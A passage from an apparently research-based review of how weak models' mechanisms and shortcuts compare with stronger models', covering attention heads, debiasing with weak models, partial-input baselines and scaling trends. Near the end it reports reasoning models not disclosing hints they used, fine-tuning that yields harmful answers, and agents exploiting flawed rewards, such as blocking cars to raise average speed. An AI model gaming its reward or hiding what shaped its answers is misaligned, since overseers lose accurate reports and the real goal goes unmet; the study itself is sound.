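Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. A high score means that this one head supplies much of the information missing from the shuffled examples.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads overlapped little or not at all. But function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, which had confounded earlier ablations. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated each type while leaving the top heads of the other intact.

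In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning a task from ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating function-vector heads did a lot of harm, while ablating induction heads did about as little as ablating random heads. A researcher who had studied only the smallest model would have found both mechanisms but greatly overestimated how much induction heads matter in the larger models.

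The disagreement with the 2022 paper is partly about what to measure. That paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrinks with size. Size doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Llama 2 7B had unusually low function-vector scores and Yin and Steinhardt aren't sure why.

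In checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and gradually lose that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Someone who labelled the heads at step 5,000 would have correctly described what many of them did at the time but been wrong about what they would do by the end of training.

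Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. The same heads seem less likely to perform both functions at once, because function-vector heads with low induction scores would then matter less than they do. Induction may not be a necessary step, though, since a model that Şahin and colleagues trained with copying largely suppressed still learned from examples about as early as a normal one.

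### Are middling models the hardest to understand?

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has conjectured that models become harder to interpret as they improve, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the right concepts and use confused ones instead. Models near human level are easier again because they have crisper concepts that people also use. Superhuman models are harder because they develop concepts that are alien to us. Olah later wrote that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

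If the conjecture is right, many weak models would be in the valley of confused concepts, which would be a problem for anyone who studies them.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) is the best direct test. It collected more than 120,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made the models easier to understand. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest seemed harder.

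This result counts against the curve's prediction that models eventually become easier to interpret as they get more capable, at least for the image models of the time. It doesn't test the predicted drop in interpretability as models first grow beyond simple ones, because GoogLeNet was already far from simple. The study also measured how well people understand individual units, and a mechanism can be easy to describe even if its units are not.

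The language models in this section fit the curve somewhat better if strength is measured on a single task. "Always say 'a'" is a very simple rule, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models have a patchy version of something better, and the 14-billion-parameter model has a fairly clean one. Similarly, two papers describe the one-layer addition network differently, while the accurate two-layer networks share one exact algorithm. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few hand-picked tasks, but it suggests that the easiest model to understand may be the least informative about its successors.

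### Differences other than strength

Two finished models usually differ in design as well as in size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated attention heads one after another in Pythia and in Qwen2.5 and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Names puzzle | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated sequences | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
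| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

In this comparison, how concentrated the mechanisms are depends far more on model family than on size. Neither Pythia nor Qwen shows mechanisms becoming more concentrated as models get stronger, but someone who compared a small Pythia model with a large Qwen model could easily conclude that they do.

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the information they can pass on. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 heads share four sets of this information. This sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, because removing one set disables seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer, so it might do something necessary for every task. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their data, tokenisation and training. Testing the explanation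 would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

The models can also differ in training objective. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, which other researchers made by further training Qwen2.5-7B to fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Dream's accuracy was 48%, compared with 24% for Qwen2.5-7B.

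Kong and colleagues then took 500 puzzles both models solved and found the 1,000 most influential connections in each model. The overlap works out at about 16 connections, compared with about 320 on the names puzzle, where Dream was slightly worse than the original. Different connections can still carry out the same algorithm, but the influential ones in Countdown also moved to much earlier layers. The stronger model seems to have reorganised its computation even on puzzles the weaker one could already solve.

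Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of the calculation may be in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition with up to six digits in the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct across three stages of training after pretraining: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

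Linear probes recovered the carries about equally well after the first stage and the last, but the written reasoning changed. When Dalton gave each version's reasoning to all three versions, all three were more accurate with the final version's text. Suppressing attention to statements about carries also disturbed later predictions more in the final version than in the first.

Dalton could read the carries from the internal activity but mostly could not control the answer through them. Swapping the carry information between problems gave exactly the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases, so it is unclear whether either version calculates with the carries that the probes detect. The final version gained 6.2 percentage points from writing out its reasoning, but that gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. The evidence therefore doesn't show that training moved the calculation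 out of the network and into the written reasoning.

The result still matters for comparing weak and capable models, because two versions can look much the same to researchers who examine only their internal activity, even though one writes more useful reasoning. Asking both for an answer without reasoning would also hide the difference.

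## Weak models used to detect shortcuts in data

Researchers who compare weak and capable models usually treat it as an open question whether a capable model would learn the same rules as a weak one. Others rely on the assumption that it would. They deliberately train a weak model, use its confident mistakes to identify shortcuts in the data, and then train a stronger model to avoid those shortcuts.

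Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) state the assumption openly in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. They argue that if a very simple network can solve a hard problem, its solution is probably a shortcut. In one test, they trained a linear classifier and a 56-layer network on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the answer. The deep network was 99.9% accurate, and the linear classifier was 2.9 percentage points worse. They treat a gap this small as a warning, and the deep network's accuracy did fall to 38% on digits without the colours. But a small gap could also mean that the task is easy, so a follow-up test on data without the suspected shortcut is still needed.

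### Three ways to make a model weak

One way to get a weak model is to use a small one. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, working mainly with MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. In MNLI, a premise can make its hypothesis true (entailment), make it false (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Their weak model, TinyBERT, had four million parameters, and their main model, BERT-base, had 110 million. After training on the same data, TinyBERT was 67% accurate and BERT-base was 84% accurate.

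Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, instead used a briefly trained copy of the main model. For MNLI, they trained it on 2,000 of the 392,000 training examples, three times each. They chose this approach after adding an artificial shortcut to the data by putting a number in front of some hypotheses. The number usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT was almost always right when the number indicated the correct label and almost always wrong when it didn't.

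Briefly trained models learn similar shortcuts from one run to the next. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models on different random samples. The models were 79% to 85% accurate on examples that a simple word-overlap rule classifies correctly, compared with 56% to 59% on the rest. They also did much better on examples that can be classified from the hypothesis alone, so a single weak model had learned at least two shortcuts.

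Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained a weak and a main image network side by side. They kept the weak one biased by changing its loss to

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives the right answer and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on what it found easy from the start.

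The main network does the reverse. Its weight for each example is

$$W = \frac{L_{\text{weak}}}{L_{\text{weak}}+L_{\text{main}}}$$

where $L$ is each network's loss on that example. Suppose the main network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.69. If the weak network gives it 0.99, the weight is about 0.01. If the weak network gives it 0.01, the weight is 0.87.

Nam and colleagues also found that a coincidental pattern does not always harm a network's accuracy. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit appeared in its own colour in 99% of the training images. When tested on images where colour and digit were unrelated, a network trained to name the digit was only 50% accurate, compared with 96% for a network trained without the coincidence. A network trained to name the colour was still 99.97% accurate. The pattern misled the network only when it was easier to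 learn than the intended rule, which fits the theory of simplicity bias.

### Training against the weak model's answers

The most common way to use the weak model is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p(y) = \frac{p_W(y)\,p_M(y)}{\sum_k p_W(k)\,p_M(k)}$$

Here $p_W$ and $p_M$ are the probabilities from the weak and main models, and the sum covers all possible answers $k$. Researchers compute the loss from the combined probability but update only the main model. After training, they discard the weak model.

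Suppose there are two possible answers and the main model gives the right one a probability of 0.5. If the weak model gives it 0.9, the combined probability is $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$. The loss falls from 0.69, which the main model would have by itself, to 0.11. The main model learns little from this example because the weak model has already accounted for the answer. The gradient on the main model's score for the right answer is proportional to one minus the combined probability:

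| Weak model's probability for the right answer | Combined probability | Loss | Relative gradient for the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

When the weak model is confidently wrong, as in the last row, the main model has to reach 0.9 to bring the combined probability up to 0.5. The main model therefore learns most from examples where the weak model's rules fail.

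Combining a weak model with the main model during training benefits from gradient starvation. The weak model's predictions already use the shortcut, so the main model receives little gradient for learning it.

### The weak model's most certain mistakes

To see which rules TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high certainty. It had answered "contradiction" on 46% of the examples, including 43% that had a negative word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. It had answered "entailment" on 51%, including 43% in which the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Other researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" seemed to trigger "contradiction", so the weak model may have learned shortcuts that nobody had listed.

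They then used a test set called HANS to test whether BERT-base takes the word-overlap shortcut. In every HANS example, the two sentences share most of their words, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the examples. For example, "The cat caught a mouse" does not entail "the mouse caught a cat".

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 67% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
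| BERT-base, ordinary training | 85% | 98% | 27% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81% | 81% | 56% |
| BERT-base, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83% | 95% | 41% |

TinyBERT answers "entailment" almost every time. BERT-base also gives that answer on about 73% of the pairs where it is wrong, so someone who had interpreted only TinyBERT would have correctly predicted a serious weakness in the stronger model. But they would have underestimated BERT-base on ordinary examples, because the accuracy bound from the section on learning theory implies that it is right on at least 53% of the MNLI examples that TinyBERT gets wrong.

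### Gains and costs

The product of experts raised BERT-base's accuracy on the misleading half of HANS from 27% to 56%. But accuracy on the other half fell by 17 points, so part of the gain may come from a general shift away from answering "entailment". Averaged over both halves, accuracy rose from 62% to 69%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. The results also varied a lot between training runs.

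Gains were smaller in question answering. Sanh and colleagues used a test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. The product of experts raised the score on this test from 54.0 to 54.9 but lowered the score on ordinary passages from 88.7 to 83.1. Mixing in the ordinary loss worked better, with scores of 56.8 on the test and 86.5 on ordinary passages. They suspect that the weak model had learned something useful in this task as well as shortcuts, and that training the main model to avoid both hurt its performance.

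Utama and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates. They weighted each training example by one minus the probability the weak model assigned to the right answer. On a test of misleading pairs, the score for recognising non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.9, while the score for recognising duplicates fell from 48.7 to 43.7. On ordinary data, the score for non-duplicates fell from 92.9 to 86.7.

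To recover some of the lost accuracy, they tried gradually restoring the weight of the easy examples during training. Partial restoration helped, but when they restored the full weight by the end, the model did no better on the misleading pairs than an ordinary model. A model can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training, so the finished model may have a shortcut that an earlier checkpoint lacked.

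The weak-model approach has the advantage of not targeting a single known shortcut. Models trained to avoid only word overlap did better than an ordinary model on two of four other inference datasets and worse on the remaining two. Models trained with a weak model did better on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

In images, the gains can be large. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, the method that Nam and colleagues developed raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 35% to 63%. A method that used the colour labels reached 60%. However, the colour shortcut was planted, and colour is much easier to learn than the shape of a digit. Natural shortcuts may not be so much easier to learn than the intended rule.

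### How weak the weak model has to be

The method can fail when the weak model is too capable. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter model and trained BERT-base against it. BERT-base then scored 97% on the misleading half of HANS but only 3% on the other half, and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to do the opposite of the weak model. A stronger weak model gets most examples right for good reasons, so the main model learns mainly from the examples the weak model gets wrong.

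Dagaev and colleagues found a different problem, which occurs when the model used to detect shortcuts is too capable. They added a small coloured line to 30% of their training photographs, red for one class and blue for the other, and weighted each photograph by how likely a network was to misclassify it. They then tested how accurately these weights separated photographs with a line from those without. Accuracy was 91.5% with a one-layer network and 70.0% with a 56-layer network, which is no better than labelling every photograph "no line". The deeper network could presumably classify both kinds of photograph with confidence, so its confidence no longer showed which ones had the line.

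The method depends on finding a model that has learned the shortcuts and not much else. Utama and colleagues looked for a weak model that was 60% to 70% accurate on unseen examples and highly confident in over 90% of its predictions. These rules of thumb would be hard to apply to a task where nobody knows how much of the accuracy comes from shortcuts.

### Newer ways to remove shortcuts

Some recent methods rely less on a weak model, or don't use one at all. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, criticise earlier work for depending on models that learn only the biases. Their method hides the words that most influence a prediction and trains the main model to give similar answers with and without them. But it still uses a model given only those words to decide how often to hide them. The method raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% without lowering its accuracy on MNLI.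 On misleading question pairs it reached 41.8%, compared with 57.4% for the weighting method that Utama and colleagues tested.

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) work directly on the capable model. They take the change that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) made to a language model's parameters, split it into components ranked by strength, and remove the weakest ones. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by a shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Sun and Troitskii describe their evidence as preliminary, but if it holds more widely, researchers could look for shortcuts in the model they care about instead of inferring them from a weaker one.

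Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model unchanged. A second model rewrites each input so that the shortcut points to a different answer, and they take a weighted average of the trained model's predictions across the rewrites. The best version came close to models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was uninformative. But the method requires someone to know what the shortcut is beforehand.

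*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea of shortcuts to a safety problem. Fine-tuning a coding model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper attributes this to the model learning to rely on a broader trait that merely correlates with insecure code in the training data. In a 32-billion-parameter model, its method removed all the harmful answers while keeping 98% of the performance on the coding task.

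### Models that see only part of the input

A researcher can also make a model weak by hiding part of the input. The model in the first section that saw only the hypothesis was 70% accurate on SNLI, compared with 91% for a model that saw both sentences. Some researchers conclude from results like this that the better model also relies on the shortcut. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a reading task on which a model that saw only the questions scored 91%, while the best standard model scored 93%. Ho and colleagues take such results to indicate that standard models "abuse shortcuts".

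This doesn't follow. By the accuracy bound, the standard model must be right on at least 22% of the questions that the question-only model gets wrong, and it could be solving all the others properly too. On SNLI, the model with both sentences must be right on at least 70% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong, so it can't be using the hypothesis alone.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models ignore the premise. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and edited the premise so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. They changed the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that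 ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and get the edited example wrong.

They made 600 examples by hand, half of them from SNLI. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, had the following accuracy on the SNLI half, with 50 examples for each change of label:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
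| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The other 300 examples came from a related task, deciding whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa was 75% to 76% accurate on these. Word-counting models that saw the full input scored 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the other, so simple changes in vocabulary did not reveal the new answers. These scores are low partly because Srikanth and Rudinger deliberately chose many examples that such a model had originally got right.

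Most of the results are good evidence that RoBERTa uses the premise, except for the change from neutral to entailment, where 42% is not clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa also stayed confident in its old answer on a small group of examples, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong clues in the unedited sentence.

### Shortcuts that a partial-input model cannot find

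If a partial-input model fails, the data may still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis has B, contradiction if it has F, and neutral if it has D. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so a model given only one sentence can't use the code word to predict the label. A model given both sentences can predict every label correctly from the code words alone.

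They also looked for a natural shortcut of this kind in SNLI. A BERT model was 70.1% accurate when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% accurate when also given the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model can predict the right answer, "contradiction", because people near a camera in the training premises tend to be smiling.

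It is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut, since people in photographs often do smile at the camera. But judging whether one sentence contradicts another should take far more than a single noun. The result also has a direct parallel in interpretability. Even a perfect explanation of the hypothesis-only model could not include this rule, because the rule depends on a word that is not in the model's input.

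### Strong models that guess the missing question

A newer problem is that a capable model may answer correctly from part of the input without using a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests but not the questions. From the choices alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the grade-school science questions correctly.

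The models' written reasoning suggests that they chose some answers using superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues compared the guessed questions with the real ones. On the science test, the two meant the same thing in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it didn't. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they chose their answers. Still, the difference is hard to explain if the models mostly used superficial cues.

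A partial-input model detects shortcuts well only if it is too weak to reconstruct the task. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) gets around this by measuring how much a model can learn from patterns in the test itself. It trains a seven-billion-parameter language model on some of the questions and answer options, without the images, and tests it on the rest. The model learned little on MMMU, a test with images, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o's success therefore seems to come from prior knowledge rather than from patterns in the test.

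*BenchMarker* (2026) flags questions as having shortcuts by asking three strong language models to answer from the choices alone and taking a majority vote. Models that saw the whole question were, if anything, slightly less accurate on the flagged questions than on others. But they were much more accurate on the questions that models can answer from the choices alone by any method. Treating every such success as a shortcut would therefore lead to a very different conclusion about how shortcuts affect test scores.

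### Testing the capable model itself

A weak model can reveal which shortcuts exist in the data, but only testing the capable model can show whether it uses them. One such test uses a contrast set, a group of near-identical examples with different right answers, like the edited pairs that Srikanth and Rudinger made. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends contrast sets and describes an earlier study that used them on multiple-choice questions. In that study, none of the language models ranked highly because of shortcuts in the answer choices.

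Writing such examples by hand is slow, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* generates them automatically. It takes a pair that the model has labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaces the premise with one from another pair chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer.

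Twelve models trained on MNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On three reading-comprehension datasets, the models changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though partial-input models beat the simplest baseline by 32 to 71 points. The strength of the shortcut in the data therefore poorly predicted whether the full-input models relied on it. The test also revealed a problem that accuracy would have hidden, since adding more worked MNLI examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but reduced the share of answers it changed from 93% to 62%.

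A model could pass this test and still rely on word overlap, because two random sentences seldom share many words. Each such test checks for only some shortcuts. To choose the right test, researchers need at least a rough idea of the shortcut, which they can get from a weak model.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, combine the two steps. They studied reward models that score other models' answers to questions about images, so that developers can train on the scores. On new examples from the dataset it had trained on, a reward model chose the better of two answers 91.4% of the time on average, but only 68.1% of the time on other datasets. Text-only versions did nearly as well as the full ones on new examples from the training dataset, so the text contained shortcuts.

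To test whether the full models relied on these shortcuts, the researchers split the unfamiliar examples by whether a text-only model got them right. The full models were 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only models got wrong. Some of that gap could exist because those examples are harder for any model. But when the researchers gave more weight in training to examples where the text-only model failed, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This is better evidence that the original reward models depended on the text.

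## How reliance on shortcuts changes as models improve

Researchers have also compared how weaker and stronger models use known shortcuts. As models improve, they rely less on some of these shortcuts and more on others, and some shortcuts are available only to models capable enough to find them. Nearly all the evidence comes from the models' answers, so it can show that reliance on a shortcut changed but not what changed inside the model.

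### A copyright tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a summary of hand-designed image features to a linear classifier, and the other was a deep neural network. They recognised horses about equally well.

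The researchers then traced each decision to the pixels that contributed most to it. The deep network relied mainly on the horse and rider, while the older classifier often relied on a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse.

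Interpreting the older classifier revealed a real flaw in the data but would have led to a wrong prediction about the deep network. Besides being stronger, the deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, so it had useful features for recognizing animals before it encountered any of the tags. A deep network trained only on the tagged photographs might have used the tag too.

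### Word overlap in language inference

The word-overlap shortcut fades more gradually. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described three versions of it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced the HANS test. A model might answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete phrase or clause from it. All four models they trained on MNLI, including BERT, did badly on examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer.

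Stronger models score higher on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy was about 63% for BERT-base, 71% for BERT-large and 77% for RoBERTa-large, which is similar in design to BERT-large but was trained on much more text. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best of these models still made many of the errors that the shortcut would produce.

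Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a small number of training examples that contradict the shortcut. Pretrained models can generalise from these few examples, but when they are too scarce, pretrained models do as badly as models without pretraining. This fits the theory that a model is more likely to learn a better rule if another available feature easily explains the exceptions. Pretraining presumably makes grammatical features more available.

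TinyBERT's errors on HANS revealed the shortcut but gave no evidence that a larger model would partly overcome it. Counting the training examples that contradict the shortcut would have been more useful for predicting this improvement.

### Texture and shape in image models

Whether reliance on texture grows or shrinks as models improve depends on which models one compares. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, the share that matched the shape was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet and 22% for ResNet-50. AlexNet is older and less accurate than ResNet-50, so judging by these two networks, reliance on texture seemed to grow as networks improved.

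Larger models later reversed this trend. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that their largest model followed the shape 87% of the time. That model also trained on far more images than ResNet-50, so its size may not be the main reason. Geirhos and colleagues had already raised ResNet-50's share to 81% by training it on images with altered textures, without making the network larger.

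The original test may also have been misleading. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that forcing a choice between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network depends on either. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. The networks depended mostly on local shape, the outlines of small parts of an object. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images relied more on texture.

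A researcher with only AlexNet and ResNet-50 would therefore have seen a trend in the wrong direction, based on a test that may not have measured what the networks relied on.

### Where a shortcut is located in an image network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for shortcuts inside four types of image network. To create one shortcut, which resembles the copyright tag, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of every photograph, matching the digit to the photograph's class in nearly all the training images. They then measured how much more often a network trained on these images misclassified photographs in which the digit was unrelated to the class.

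To find out which layers were responsible, they trained mixed networks, in which some layers learned from the images with the shortcut and the rest learned from clean images. If $E$ is the error rate on the clean test, the damage done by the shortcut splits into two parts:

$$E_{\text{shortcut}}-E_{\text{clean}}=(E_{\text{shortcut}}-E_{\text{mixed}})+(E_{\text{mixed}}-E_{\text{clean}})$$

When the early layers of the mixed network learn from clean images and the later ones from images with the shortcut, the first bracket measures how much the early layers of the ordinary shortcut network increase the later layers' use of the shortcut. If the error rates were 40% for the shortcut network, 20% for the mixed one and 10% for the clean one, this effect would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points between the shortcut and clean networks. Reversing which layers learn from clean images measures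 how far the early layers have lost the features that identify the real object.

No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing features of the real object. This pattern varied a lot. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset and the type of network explained 87% of the variation in where the encoding happened.

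Two networks can fail the same behavioural test even though the shortcut affects different layers in each. A researcher who had located the shortcut in one network would therefore have to search for it again in a different type of network. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared designs and datasets, not weaker and stronger versions of one network, so it's unclear how much the location changes with strength alone.

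### Planted cues in prompts

Larger language models can be more vulnerable to shortcuts in the examples they receive. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models prompts with four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They ended every example that had one of the labels with a cue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They also added the cue to test reviews with the opposite label, so a model's accuracy would fall if it followed the cue.

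They tested two GPT-2 models and four OPT models, an open family from Meta. These are the OPT results, averaged over three sets of reviews and one set of social media posts:

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with the planted word | Drop with the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
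| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Adding the cue only to the prompt or only to the test reviews changed accuracy by less than five points, so the large drops came from the link between cue and label. In prompts with eight examples, putting the cue in one example caused a larger drop than putting it in half of them.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on planted cues. The OPT results support this much better when the cue is a word than when it is a sentence. With the word, the drop in accuracy roughly doubled between the two largest models, though it hadn't grown steadily before that. With the sentence, the drop barely changed with size. The largest model also started out more accurate, so its accuracy had further to fall. On reviews with the misleading sentence, it was still right 57% of the time,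 slightly more often than the smallest model.

The difference between the GPT-2 models is larger but harder to interpret. With the planted word, accuracy on reviews fell by an average of 1.0 points in the smaller model and 33.7 in the larger one. But the smaller model was barely better than guessing to begin with. A model that hasn't learned the task from the prompt may not have learned the shortcut either, so its small drop isn't evidence of robustness. With the planted sentence, the smaller model did lose 42.5 points on one dataset.

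The smallest OPT model would therefore have been a good guide to how the largest responds to the sentence, but a poor guide to how it responds to the word. The smaller GPT-2 would have been a poor guide to the larger one on most of these tests. All of these measurements are of the models' answers only, so they don't show whether the larger models have a new mechanism for finding cues or a stronger version of one the smaller models already had.

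### Whether newer models still follow planted cues

Other work, including the survey by Song and colleagues, broadly supports the trend with size, for both shortcuts a model picks up from examples in its prompt and preferences it already has after training. Even strong models can have such preferences. For example, GPT-4 could decode at least half of the messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts, but fewer than 3% for any other shift.

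Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also found in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, both with and without examples in the prompt. But asking the models to reason step by step before answering notably reduced their use of shortcuts. Many of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 reason before answering by default, so a trend measured in models that answer immediately may not extend to them.

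Reasoning models can still rely on cues, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, prompts that included hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it only 25% of the time and R1 39%. The experiment didn't compare models of different sizes, and using a hint is sometimes reasonable. It's still unclear whether the trend with size that Tang and colleagues reported holds for current models.

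### Flawed rewards that stronger agents exploit

Some shortcuts require skill. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward actions more likely. If the reward measures the real goal imperfectly, a model may be able to score well without achieving the goal, but a weak model may be unable to find or carry out a strategy for doing so.

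Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and the management of an epidemic. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, how finely the agents could control their actions and how accurately they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true goal. In some cases, performance on the true goal fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability.

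One flawed reward was the average speed of the cars around a motorway junction, where the true goal was a short journey. The larger agents learned to stop cars from merging onto the motorway, which can raise the average speed. Suppose ten cars share the road at 12 metres per second. If two of them wait on the slip road instead and the other eight drive at 20, the average rises to 16, even though the two waiting cars never arrive.

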